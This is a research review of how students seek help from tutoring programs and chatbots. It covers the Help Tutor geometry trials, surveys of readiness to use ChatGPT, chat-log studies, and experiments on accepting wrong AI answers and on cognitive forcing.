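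A student who wants instrumental help can read an early hint and try again, while one who wants executive help can click until the answer appears. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues report in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that students clicked through to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, in 82% of the episodes in which they asked for hints. They hardly used the glossary. After several mistakes in a row without a hint, they were more likely to try again than to ask for one.

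LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a page from the Pittsburgh research centre that hosted the work, reports that misuse of help made up 36% of all actions in one geometry unit. That figure counts every click, so a student who clicks rapidly through four hints adds four actions. If each burst of clicks counts once, the figure drops to 14%.

Students had reasons for behaving like this. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, the project's own page by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, reports that some students believed that only weak people ask for help, and that making an error is better than asking for a hint. So asking for help still threatened some students' self-image when the helper was a machine. The program's scoring also encouraged guessing. It estimated a student's skill from the first action on each step, so a lucky guess earned full credit and a wrong one was penalized no more than a request for a hint.

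Some students click through to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, then copy it and move on. A few seem to treat the step as a worked example instead, and work out for themselves why the answer is right. An analysis of tutor records that Koedinger and colleagues cite found that students who spent a long time on that hint tended to learn more. Roll, Baker and colleagues, in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, followed 38 high-school students for two months and compared what they did on each step with their success on later steps that needed the same skill. As the title indicates, avoiding help can also have benefits.

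### A tutor for help-seeking

The team wrote a set of rules, in a form a computer could apply, for what a good help-seeker would do at each moment. Under these rules, students should take enough time to read problems and hints. They should use help if a step is unfamiliar, if they have no clear idea what to do, or if they have made a mistake they can't fix. They should look in the glossary if they half remember a theorem, but ask for a hint if the step is completely unfamiliar, because hints deal with the particular problem.

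An early version of the model had 57 rules and classed 72% of the actions in existing records as unproductive. It required students to take their time before every attempt, but the records showed a lot of learning among students who answered quickly on steps they were good at. The team changed the model to allow quick answers on such steps.

The Help Tutor checks a student's actions against these rules and displays a message when the two differ. A student who rushes sees a warning that hurrying may lead to later errors, and one who keeps guessing sees "Perhaps you should ask for a hint". The program marks help-seeking separately from geometry, so a correct guess counts as a help-seeking error but a wrong attempt at a familiar step does not. The program never praised good help-seeking, an omission that Koedinger and colleagues call somewhat unfortunate in retrospect.

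The messages were meant to teach the habit, so the program left the choice to the student and did not, for example, lock the hint button. The team expected students to carry the habit over to other subjects. There was some reason to think they could, because students' mistakes in asking for help were very similar in a geometry unit and a unit on scatterplots (a correlation of 0.89).

### Two classroom trials

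Roll and colleagues tested the Help Tutor in two trials in Pennsylvania schools. Both compared it with the ordinary Geometry Cognitive Tutor, which already had hints and marking, so the trials measure what the help-seeking support added.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 2005 | February to April 2006 |
| Students taking part | 60 | 84 |
| Average time per student | 4.5 hours | 12 hours |
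| Support | Help Tutor | Help Tutor, a classroom lesson and self-assessment exercises |
| Help-seeking in the program | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Answers to questions about help-seeking | No better | Better |
| Use of hints in a paper test | No better | No better |
| Geometry | No better | No better |

The student numbers come from the project's page. The journal article, *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011), gives 58 and 67, presumably because some students' data were incomplete.

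In the first trial, the Help Tutor classed 17% of students' actions as help-seeking errors. Students who made more of these errors learned less geometry (a correlation of −0.42), which suggested that the tutor's rules identified behavior that mattered for learning. Students with the Help Tutor made fewer of these errors while they used it. But *The Help Tutor* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2006), the conference paper on this trial, reports no evidence that they had learned the help-seeking skills or knew more geometry.

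For the second trial, the team added a short lesson with video examples of good and bad help-seeking. They also added exercises in which students predicted whether they could apply a theorem, tried it, and compared the result with their prediction. These exercises took about a tenth of the time and addressed Nelson-Le Gall's first stage, noticing the need for help. Students used the package in two units, on angles and on quadrilaterals, a month apart.

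It is harder to tell whether the improvement lasted, because the accounts differ. Koedinger and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They found no improvement on a paper test in which some questions came with optional hints, and no difference in what students did first on a new step, before the Help Tutor could comment. Students seem to have been following the messages without forming a new habit. Koedinger and colleagues also note that nobody had measured help-seeking in later units of the program.

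The journal article and the project page do report how students used hints in the month after the second unit, when every student was back on the ordinary program. Students who had received the support spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds for the others (p < 0.01). They also clicked less deeply into the hints, to level 2.2 on average compared with 2.6, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). Based on the reported test statistics, the differences are about 0.9 and 0.5 standard deviations.

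Students' improved help-seeking lasted at least a month in the same program, with different geometry topics, but did not carry over to their work on paper. The lasting improvement is encouraging, since few of the chatbot trials include a delayed test. However, the evidence comes from about 50 students and two of several measures of help-seeking, and the improvement was consistently significant only after students had worked with the support in both units.

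### Better habits, the same geometry

Both groups improved at geometry by about the same amount, which Roll and colleagues call a virtual tie. The second trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. A simple comparison of two groups of about 33 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But if better help-seeking had improved geometry scores by much, some sign of it should have appeared in one of the two trials.

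Because help-seeking errors correlated with poor learning, a learning gain had seemed likely. Roll and colleagues suggest that both may occur because some students don't care much about geometry. Such students click through hints and learn little, and slowing their clicking does not increase their interest. In the project team's interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's advice but disliked getting it. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the team's suggestion that students may already have the right skills but prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later.

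Another possibility is that the rules covered how students obtained hints but not what they did with them. The Help Tutor could record that a student had looked at a hint for 12 seconds, but not whether the student had connected the theorem in the hint with the angles in the diagram.

In the same chapter, Koedinger and colleagues review other additions to tutoring programs, which support this reading. Scooter, an animated character, looked displeased when students clicked or guessed their way to an answer, and gave them extra exercises on what they had skipped. Observers saw 18% of students clicking or guessing this way with Scooter and 33% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, but the two groups learned about the same amount. The students who got the most extra exercises had started behind the rest and caught up.

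ProgressTips, a system by other researchers, gave students advice between problems. The advice changed how students misused the program but did not reduce the misuse. They still learned more. Another version of the geometry program made students name the theorem behind every step and told them whether they were right. These students solved about half as many steps in the same time as students who didn't have to explain. They did just as well on ordinary problems, and better at giving reasons and recognising problems that lacked enough information to solve.

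| Addition to the program | Use of help or misuse of the program | Learning of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Help Tutor | Better, and partly lasting | No better |
| Scooter | Probably less misuse | No better overall |
| ProgressTips | Misuse changed form | Better |
| Naming the theorem | Not measured | Better |

Changing a habit and improving learning are therefore separate results, and a trial has to measure both. The French workshop doubled how often students followed up after a vague question but raised their scores only slightly. Koedinger and colleagues point out that students had to name the theorem to finish a problem but could finish it while misusing the hints. Tao's students also had to write reasons as part of their task, and this requirement helped them reject flawed comments on their proposals. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the programs differed in many other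 ways.

The lesson also affects how students behave. Differences between lessons explained 55% of the variation in how much students misused the program over a year, while stable differences between students could explain at most 16%. Bored students were about twice as likely as others to start misusing it within the next three minutes. Two studies found no link between misuse and wanting to outperform others, which is surprising because such goals play a large part in classroom research.

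### Reliable hints and unreliable chatbots

The Cognitive Tutor's hints were nearly always right because they came from the same model of the correct solution that the program used to mark the work. The program also marked each step within seconds, so a student who followed a hint soon knew whether the step was correct. Without these safeguards, a chatbot can explain a theorem that does not apply, and the student may hand in the result without learning of the mistake.

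Because the hints were reliable, the Help Tutor's rules have no step for checking whether a hint is true. They end with reading the hint carefully and trying again. In the terms used for AI feedback, over-reliance was hardly possible, so students could err only by rejecting good help or by using it without thinking. A question from the second trial's test illustrates this. The program has marked an answer wrong that the student believes is right, and the student has to choose what to do next. One option is to look for the mistake, another is to ask for a hint, and a third, which begins "The Tutor must have made a mistake", is to type the same answer again.

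With the Cognitive Tutor, the third option was a poor choice. With a chatbot, a student who suspects the feedback is wrong could be right, as was the student whose correct physics solution an AI system marked wrong because the axes pointed in an unusual direction. Even then, repeating the answer doesn't help, and the student would do better to work through the step again or consult a textbook. Students may not think to do this if years of reliable teachers and programs have taught them that the helper is right, though these trials didn't test whether that habit carries over to chatbots.

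Chatbots also make it easier to get an answer without reading an explanation. In the Cognitive Tutor, students had to click past several explanations to reach the answer and might read some on the way, but many chatbots give the full solution in their first reply. A student who asks for explanations and reads them slowly, as the Help Tutor taught, will probably understand a good reply better. It's less clear that these habits help with a bad reply, because a false explanation can also be easy to follow.

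A Help Tutor for chatbots that covered the fifth stage would be hard to build. The original could prompt a student to ask for a hint because it had the correct answer and an estimate of the student's skill. To comment on whether a student had accepted a chatbot's reply too easily, a program would need a way to check whether the reply was right. Researchers can do this by planting errors, and schools can do it for exercises with known answers, but a student doing ordinary homework with a chatbot would get no such feedback.

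## Whether students are ready to seek help from AI tools

The Help Tutor's designers could follow every click students made when they asked for help. Much of the research on students and chatbots relies instead on questionnaires about whether students feel ready to use one. A questionnaire can measure whether students are willing to use an AI tool and confident about it. But being ready can also mean being able to use AI help well, and researchers have to observe students at work to measure whether they ask for what they need, notice when the reply is wrong and learn something from it.

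### Willing and confident in Malaysia and Indonesia

In *From novice to navigator* (*Education and Information Technologies*, 2023), Adams, Chuah and colleagues surveyed 373 students at a Malaysian public university in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly all were first-year students who studied online. The students rated ten statements on readiness and ten on usefulness from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), then answered four open questions.

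| Statement, in shortened form | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| I should be careful about sharing sensitive information | Readiness | 3.35 |
| ChatGPT can help me learn | Readiness | 3.33 |
| ChatGPT makes assignments easier | Usefulness | 3.30 |
| I have a stable connection and a device | Readiness | 3.21 |
| I would attend training | Readiness | 3.01 |
| ChatGPT improves my critical thinking | Usefulness | 2.99 |
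| I have the skills to use ChatGPT effectively | Readiness | 2.98 |
| My university gives adequate guidelines | Readiness | 2.52 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that students have the proficiency, the willingness and the technology to use ChatGPT. The ratings support the claims about willingness and technology, but the only evidence of proficiency is that students tended to agree that they had the skills, which nobody tested. None of the 20 statements is about whether a student can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Agreement always counts as a sign of readiness or usefulness, so a student who agreed with everything would look very ready. Some statements measure something else, such as the quality of the student's internet connection.

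In the open answers, about 60% of students described ChatGPT as useful for their studies. Several worried that relying on it would make people lazy or less creative.

Adams and colleagues asked students how often they used ChatGPT but did not compare the ratings of frequent and occasional users. Chuah and Sumintono (2024) did, in *University Student Readiness and Academic Integrity in Using ChatGPT and AI Tools for Assessments*, using the same 20 statements and 12 more on academic integrity. Chuah worked on both studies, and many of the students are probably the same, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The second study began with 374 students at a Malaysian public university, and the counts of users in the first also add up to 374, although its stated sample is 373.

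Chuah and Sumintono removed 50 responses with extreme or inconsistent answers, then grouped the remaining students by how strongly they agreed with the questionnaire overall. About 25% of those who used ChatGPT less than once a week had high or very high agreement, compared with 36% of weekly users, 47% of those who used it more than once a week and 50% of daily users. Ratings of readiness and usefulness differed significantly with frequency of use, but ratings on academic integrity did not.

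Chuah and Sumintono suggest that regular use makes students readier to seek help from AI tools. It is just as likely that readiness leads to regular use, since students who find a tool useful will open it more often. Frequent use is also not a reliable sign of good judgement, since the engineering students who used AI more often judged GPT-5.1's physics solutions less accurately.

Chuah and Sumintono also write that many students are not fully prepared, which seems to contradict the first study. They base this on a Rasch analysis, a method that places students and statements on one scale according to how easily students agree. Seven of the ten readiness statements were harder than average to agree with. But the method sets the average difficulty of the statements at zero, so some will always be harder than average, however ready the students feel. The hardest one was about the university's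 guidelines, so its difficulty reflects the university more than its students. One of the easiest to agree with was about verifying sources from AI tools, so students know they ought to check, but the questionnaire did not measure whether they do.

A later Indonesian survey, *Assessing Student Readiness and Perceptions of ChatGPT in Learning* (Martha, Widowati and Rahayu, 2025), had similar results. It found generally high readiness among 373 students (coincidentally the same number as in Malaysia) from several universities. Students valued ChatGPT for finishing assignments, clarifying difficult concepts and reducing stress, and some worried about its effect on critical thinking. These results make it less likely that the enthusiasm was peculiar to one Malaysian campus, but they also rely on students' self-reports.

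### Why students ask for hints or for answers

Newer surveys measure whether students want instrumental help (a hint or an explanation) or executive help (the finished answer). *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, a conference paper from April 2026, analyses answers from 1,015 students at American colleges and universities. It uses structural equation modelling, which estimates the links between several attitudes at once, to look for what predicts students' intentions to seek each kind of help.

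Students who trusted AI content had more favourable attitudes to using it. Surprisingly, so did students who worried about relying on it. Those whose professors encouraged AI use, or whose degree course taught it, felt more social approval for it. Students who were confident about getting help from AI, or who used it often, felt more in control. But neither attitudes, social approval nor feeling in control significantly predicted whether students intended to seek instrumental help, such as a hint, or executive help, such as the answer.

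*Help-Seeking 2.0*, from the same conference, found a clearer link between motivation and AI use among undergraduates in science and engineering. Students who had low expectations of success, little interest and a strong sense of the drawbacks were more likely to use AI for quick answers. Those who saw high practical value tended to use it instrumentally. In *How, Not How Much?*, Tsarmpou, Gavroglou and colleagues surveyed 107 undergraduates at the American College of Greece and found that instrumental users were more engaged in their studies than executive users, though both groups used AI equally often.

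All three surveys classify students by how they say they use AI or intend to use it. Researchers found that such self-reports hardly matched students' behaviour in German schools.

### What students do with the help

Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, studied 112 ninth-graders at three academic-track schools. Before using a chatbot to prepare for a maths test, students chose their goals, such as understanding concepts, learning procedures, solving specific problems or finishing as soon as possible. They then chatted freely for about half an hour. Only 32.9% of their requests matched their stated goals, compared with the 32.4% expected if goals and requests were unrelated.

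Of the students' 880 relevant messages, 82% were requests for help, and only 2% commented on the quality of a reply or on the student's own progress. The 2% doesn't show how often students considered quality, because they could judge a reply without typing anything. They looked at each reply for an average of two and a half minutes. But about a fifth of the requests asked the chatbot to verify or confirm something, which is not an independent check because the chatbot may repeat its own mistake.

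During the session, students also shifted from asking for explanations towards asking for answers and confirmation. Students whose requests moved one standard deviation further towards explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the later test without AI, after allowing for the earlier test and other features of the chat. The overall share of requests for explanations did not predict scores on that test. The higher scores may reflect motivation, if more motivated students kept asking for explanations. The researchers also did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

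Students may also be less likely to evaluate help from an AI than help from a person. In *Unpacking Help-Seeking Process Through Multimodal Learning Analytics*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues compared 38 students who got help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. Those with ChatGPT tended to skip evaluation, the last stage of help-seeking. *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT* (2024), a set of webinar slides from the Society for Learning Analytics Research, reports that students asked ChatGPT practical questions that improved their work and found it socially easier than asking the expert. The concern about evaluation arose when they sought executive help, such as asking ChatGPT to link two sentences better.

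ChatGPT deserves less trust than an expert, so students have more reason to check it. But a student can judge a rewritten sentence at a glance and leave hardly any trace, so some checking may have gone unrecorded. With only 38 students, a few who rushed could also account for much of the difference. Some of the same researchers later ran a larger comparison, *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), in which one group used ChatGPT, another chatted live with a writing expert, a third had automated writing feedback and a fourth had no help. The title refers to the worry that students will rely on the AI to monitor their work.

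Students give a much more reassuring account of themselves in interviews. *Efficiency vs. effectiveness* (2026), a study listed by Utrecht University, reports interviews with 20 science and engineering students at a large Swedish university. They said they tried a problem alone first, then used ChatGPT because it was easy to ask. They went to classmates to talk through concepts and to instructors for complex or high-stakes matters. They said they trusted ChatGPT selectively, checked its output against course material or with other people, and preferred explanations to finished answers.

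These accounts may well be sincere. The students may check when an exam depends on it and skip checking in a short laboratory task. But students can't report errors they failed to notice, and people remember the occasions when they caught a mistake. The interviews are better evidence that students know what good checking looks like than of how often they do it.

### Following ChatGPT when it was right and when it was wrong

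*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study at Johns Hopkins University, compared what students did with right and wrong advice. It analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used GPT-4 for quiz problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The study took place in autumn 2023, and for half an hour ChatGPT replaced the older students who usually led the study sessions. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply was correct, whether it addressed the question, and whether the student followed it. The table combines these counts.

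| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Right final answer among those who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 (50%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 (57%) |

Students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct and relevant advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was only about 0.2 by the usual formula, roughly one standard error above zero. They ignored nearly all the irrelevant replies, but many of those were easy to dismiss. In one, for example, ChatGPT asked which problem the student meant.

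Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, partly because 46 conversations ended with a student ignoring correct and relevant advice and getting the problem wrong, while only 13 ended with a student following wrong advice to a wrong answer. But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had many more chances to make the first mistake. Relative to those chances, they made the two mistakes at nearly the same rate, 22% for the first and 23% for the second.

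GPT-4o probably labelled some correct replies as wrong. More than half the students who followed "wrong" advice got the right answer, a higher share than among those who followed correct and relevant advice. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on more than 85% of a small set of test cases, but because ChatGPT was usually right, mislabelling even a small share of its correct replies could account for much of the "wrong" group. If GPT-4o misjudged one reply in ten, about half of the 56 replies it labelled wrong were correct. Students may therefore have judged the advice better than the table suggests.

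A more dependable result is that students often failed to use good advice. One asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. The student was right to rely on this answer, but also needed to know some physics to benefit from it. Almost half of the 182 students had only one conversation with ChatGPT, although they typically saw three problems.

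Students in other settings have been more persistent. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes undergraduates who often clarified their request and tried again when ChatGPT misunderstood them. But a chatbot can also replace studying. Lim and Bannert (2026), in *How do students regulate their learning with a genAI chatbot?*, found that students who chose to use a chatbot got higher essay scores than those who didn't, but that those who used it for longer spent less time reading.

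### Teaching a programming class to ask for explanations

Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, tried to teach better help-seeking in a real course. They followed two elective computing classes at different Dutch high schools. One class of 18 students received the teaching, and the other, of 19, did not. Most students were beginners. They all wrote code in an online notebook with a built-in chatbot, Juno, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and had instructions to guide students without giving direct solutions. The software logged every question, error and code run.

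The 18 students in the class used Juno without guidance for six weeks and then took a midterm exam without it. Those who had sent Juno more messages tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.50). This seems to be at least partly because students with less programming experience sent more messages, and the correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for experience.

The kind of question students asked was more closely related to their grades than the number of questions. The larger the share of a student's questions that were executive, the lower the midterm grade (−0.85, p < 0.001), while instrumental questions had almost no relation to grades (−0.05). Nearly a fifth of all messages were exercise questions that students had copied from the notebook. The −0.85 correlation is very strong, but it comes from 18 students, and in the comparison class the correlation with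 final grades was weak and not significant (−0.26). Students may also ask for solutions because they are already struggling, in which case the requests are more a result of low grades than a cause.

The researchers then taught students the difference between instrumental and executive help-seeking, starting with a whole-class discussion. For example, a student who asks Juno to fix the code is seeking executive help, while one who asks for the difference between "=" and "==" is seeking instrumental help. Each student then met briefly with a researcher to review their own questions to Juno. The course continued for another six weeks and ended with a final exam, again without the chatbot.

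Among the 14 students with data from both periods, the share of executive questions had been rising before the teaching and fell significantly afterwards (p = 0.036). Before the teaching, students typically hit an error, asked Juno for a fix and pasted in the code. Afterwards, they more often got something working, consulted Juno, and then completed another step successfully.

The average exam grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56 out of 10, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The two exams covered different material and may have differed in difficulty, so even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret. One student, Mary (a pseudonym), stopped pasting in errors and began to ask about general methods, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Another, Sam, went from 58% executive questions to 64% instrumental ones, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues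 suggest that better questions could not make up for what Sam didn't know. The Help Tutor had also improved students' use of hints without improving their geometry.

The comparison class used Juno without guidance for the whole course. Its students lost interest after the first weeks and went back to asking their teacher. Their share of executive questions fluctuated and, if anything, fell, though they sent few messages in the later weeks. Valle Torre and colleagues describe the improvement in the taught class as a direct result of the intervention. That is plausible, since the improvement came right after the teaching, but the study design can't establish it. The classes were in different schools and weren't randomly assigned, and the comparison class took no midterm.

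Students may also have learned from the individual meetings that someone was reading their messages. A student who wanted a finished answer could have asked a classmate, or ChatGPT on another device, leaving only the better questions in Juno's logs. The researchers asked students to use only Juno in class but did not strictly enforce this.

Valle Torre and colleagues did not systematically check whether Juno's answers were correct, so the study does not show whether students became better at rejecting wrong ones. Programming students have some protection, because code with a bad mistake often fails as soon as they run it. A student who asks a chatbot about a historical event gets no error message when the explanation is wrong. Students in other subjects could therefore learn to ask better questions, as this class did, and still accept a wrong explanation.

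### Why feeling ready is weak evidence of judgement

Students who miss an AI's mistakes usually don't find out unless a teacher marks the work or the code crashes. Without that feedback, they have little information for rating themselves accurately. The wrong answers they accept add to their impression that the tool works and that they use it well, just as right answers do, so their confidence can grow with use even if their judgement doesn't improve.

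Many readiness questions also come closer to measuring how readily students accept AI output than how well they judge it. Malaysian students, for example, rated how comfortable and how keen they were to use ChatGPT's content in assignments. A student who accepts nearly everything could honestly give both statements the top rating, while one who checks each claim and rejects many might give a low rating and so appear less ready despite having better judgement. The French students' questionnaire answers also did not predict how they used a chatbot.

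Surveys are still useful for questions that students can answer from their own experience. The Malaysian students rated their university's guidelines lowest and were fairly willing to attend training, and both findings are worth knowing for a university. Interviews can reveal which checks students know about, and chat logs can show what they ask for. To estimate students' judgement from logs, researchers also need a reliable record of which replies were right, as the doubtful labels at Johns Hopkins show. A test with correct and incorrect answers measures judgement more directly.

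A readiness score can miss whether students check ChatGPT's answers. One Malaysian student, who got different answers from Google and didn't know which was accurate, wrote, "I will ask ChatGPT which is the correct one." Another used ChatGPT to start assignments but knew that its facts might be unreliable, and wrote, "I fact-check all ChatGPT's info". Both could truthfully agree that they were familiar with ChatGPT, confident about learning to use it and convinced that it helped them learn.

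## Why training helps in some cases and not in others

Good training would get students to check ChatGPT's answers elsewhere instead of asking it to confirm them. Some trials moved students in that direction and others did not, but the trials also differed in length, content and outcomes measured.

| Trial | Time spent | What students learned | What the test measured | Delay before the test | Result |
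|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, text | About 3 minutes | How ChatGPT works and fails | Accepting right and wrong solutions to puzzles | None | More right solutions rejected, no clear fall in wrong ones accepted |
| Milan, game | A few minutes | Explaining why a plan works and when it would fail | Reasoning and ideas in a business case | Minutes | Better reasoning with and without ChatGPT, no higher marks |
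| China, script for AI comments | 15 to 25 minutes | Judging and applying comments | Marks for revised essays | Over three essays | Larger improvements, including on an essay revised without AI |
| France, workshop | 2 hours | Questioning a chatbot | Handling vague prompts and answers | 2 days | Twice as many follow-up questions, some sign of better judgement |
| Netherlands, programming class | A discussion and a short meeting | Asking for explanations instead of solutions | Kinds of question, exam grades | The next 6 weeks | Fewer requests for solutions, no clear rise in grades |
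| Pennsylvania, second Help Tutor trial | 12 hours, mostly geometry | When to ask for a hint | Use of hints, geometry | Up to 1 month | Better use of hints in the same program, no gain in geometry |
| Nebraska, lateral reading | 5 hours | Finding out who is behind a page | Judging online sources | End of semester | Gain of about a seventh of the scale |
| Uganda, health claims | 12 hours | Concepts for judging treatments | Questions on those concepts | End of term and 1 year | Large gain, smaller after a year |
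| Bihar, misinformation | 4 sessions over 4 months | Checking information, false health beliefs | Telling true claims from false | Up to 4 months | Better, later on politics too |

The Chongqing trial is missing because Xiong has not published its results.

The longest courses on judging claims had good results, but time alone does not explain the pattern. Twelve hours with the Help Tutor left students no better at geometry, while a few minutes of the Milan game had large effects on how students reasoned in writing. How closely the test resembles the lesson seems to matter more. The Milan and Ugandan students did in the test what they had just practised, but the Estonian students had read advice they could hardly use on the puzzles. None of the three longest courses on judging claims tested students on a chatbot's answers.

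Because these trials are so different, comparing them can only suggest why training helps in some cases and not in others. Other research offers more direct evidence on whether students lack the subject knowledge to spot mistakes, don't make the effort, or overestimate themselves, and on whether it would be better to change the tool than to train students.

### Knowing the subject

Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007) that how well people think critically depends on what they know about the subject. He contrasts this with riding a bicycle, a skill people can use anywhere once they have learned it. A student who has memorised the rule "consider other explanations" may still know too little about the subject to think of one.

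Willingham describes an experiment in which people read worked solutions to several problems, including one about buying vegetables for a garden. They then had to solve a problem about a marching band that needed the same calculation, but only 19% saw the connection. They had focused more on the problem's subject, vegetables, than on its mathematics. Similarly, a student who has learned to spot a missing step in a chatbot's science answers may not notice one in its economics answers.

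*Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) provides the main contrary evidence. It combined 341 results from experiments and quasi-experiments that used standardised tests of critical thinking. On average, teaching raised general critical-thinking skills by 0.30 standard deviations and subject-specific ones, such as judging evidence in biology, by 0.57. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring helped most.

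General skills did improve, so schools can teach them to some extent. Gains were nearly twice as large within a subject, though some of that gap may arise because tests of subject-specific skills are often closer to the lessons. Standardised tests use everyday material that requires no special knowledge, so a higher score doesn't show that a student could find a mistake in an unfamiliar subject, which is the ability that Willingham doubts.

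Lateral reading partly avoids the problem, because students who look up a source can use knowledge they don't have themselves. This may help explain why the students in Bihar also improved on politics, which their course had not covered.

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues tested how much subject knowledge helps pupils judge AI answers. Pepper, a humanoid robot, gave answers from GPT-3.5 to 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 at a school in Hatfield, England. For each of 20 questions from the Year 3 curriculum, the pupils wrote down their own answer, then heard the robot's answer and rated it on a five-point scale of faces. They recognised 72% of the robot's wrong answers and 76.5% of its right ones.

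The table uses the paper's counts to split the ratings by whether the pupil had solved the question. It leaves out partly correct robot answers and counts "undecided" as not accepting.

| Pupil's own answer | Robot's right answers accepted | Robot's wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Wrong | 41% | 18% | 0.7 |

Pupils who had solved the question judged the robot's answers far better, mostly because they accepted right answers. Pupils who had got the question wrong rated 44% of the robot's right answers as wrong. A pupil who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, for example, will conclude that a robot answering 56 has made a mistake. Lack of knowledge therefore caused a good deal of under-reliance, which more warnings about AI would not fix.

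Unlike students at home, the pupils heard the robot apologise and read out the correct answer after each mistake, so they soon knew that it could be wrong. They also sat in groups of up to 20 and may have influenced one another. Older pupils were no better at spotting mistakes, although all the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum. Helal and colleagues suggest that the robot may have distracted them.

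Knowing the subject does not always stop people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public recruited online made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong too 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the others. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. The tutors probably knew enough to get some of these questions right but followed the AI anyway.

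### Making the effort to check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where people hand over one step and keep control of the reasoning. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

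Participants could consult ChatGPT during the puzzles. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without ChatGPT solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

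In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table covers the puzzles on which people consulted ChatGPT. The last two columns were calculated from the reported percentages using the usual formulas.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance tendency |
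|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

This looks like better judgement, since people rejected more of the wrong advice while following slightly more of the right advice. Nobody had taught them anything about AI or the puzzles, so they must already have had some unused ability to spot mistakes. If students are like these adults, a lesson on chatbots' failings may not help them much because it gives them no new reason to make the effort.

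Even with rewards and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong advice. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no access to it. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more. The feedback is harder to reproduce in homework.

Shaw and Nave also propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation, but their results do not depend on this theory. People who know that ChatGPT usually gets such puzzles right have good reason to follow it, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

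A designer can require people to think before they can see or accept the AI's answer, instead of paying them to think. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it usually means making people commit to their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with American adults who had to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some participants chose an ingredient to replace before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others waited 30 seconds for it. A comparison group immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. The simulated AI was right for three meals in four.

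When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the comparison groups. Across all the meals, both found the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). These averages imply that the forcing groups accepted the AI's right suggestions about 5 percentage points less often, so their lower agreement with wrong suggestions came partly from better judgement and partly from suspicion. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that answering first works best. People also found the forcing versions more complex to use.

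Answering first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who worked alone before getting a chatbot could use it to test and strengthen their thinking, but only if they had enough time. When time was short, as it is for a student who starts an essay the night before the deadline, late access brought hardly any benefit, and people did better with the chatbot from the start.

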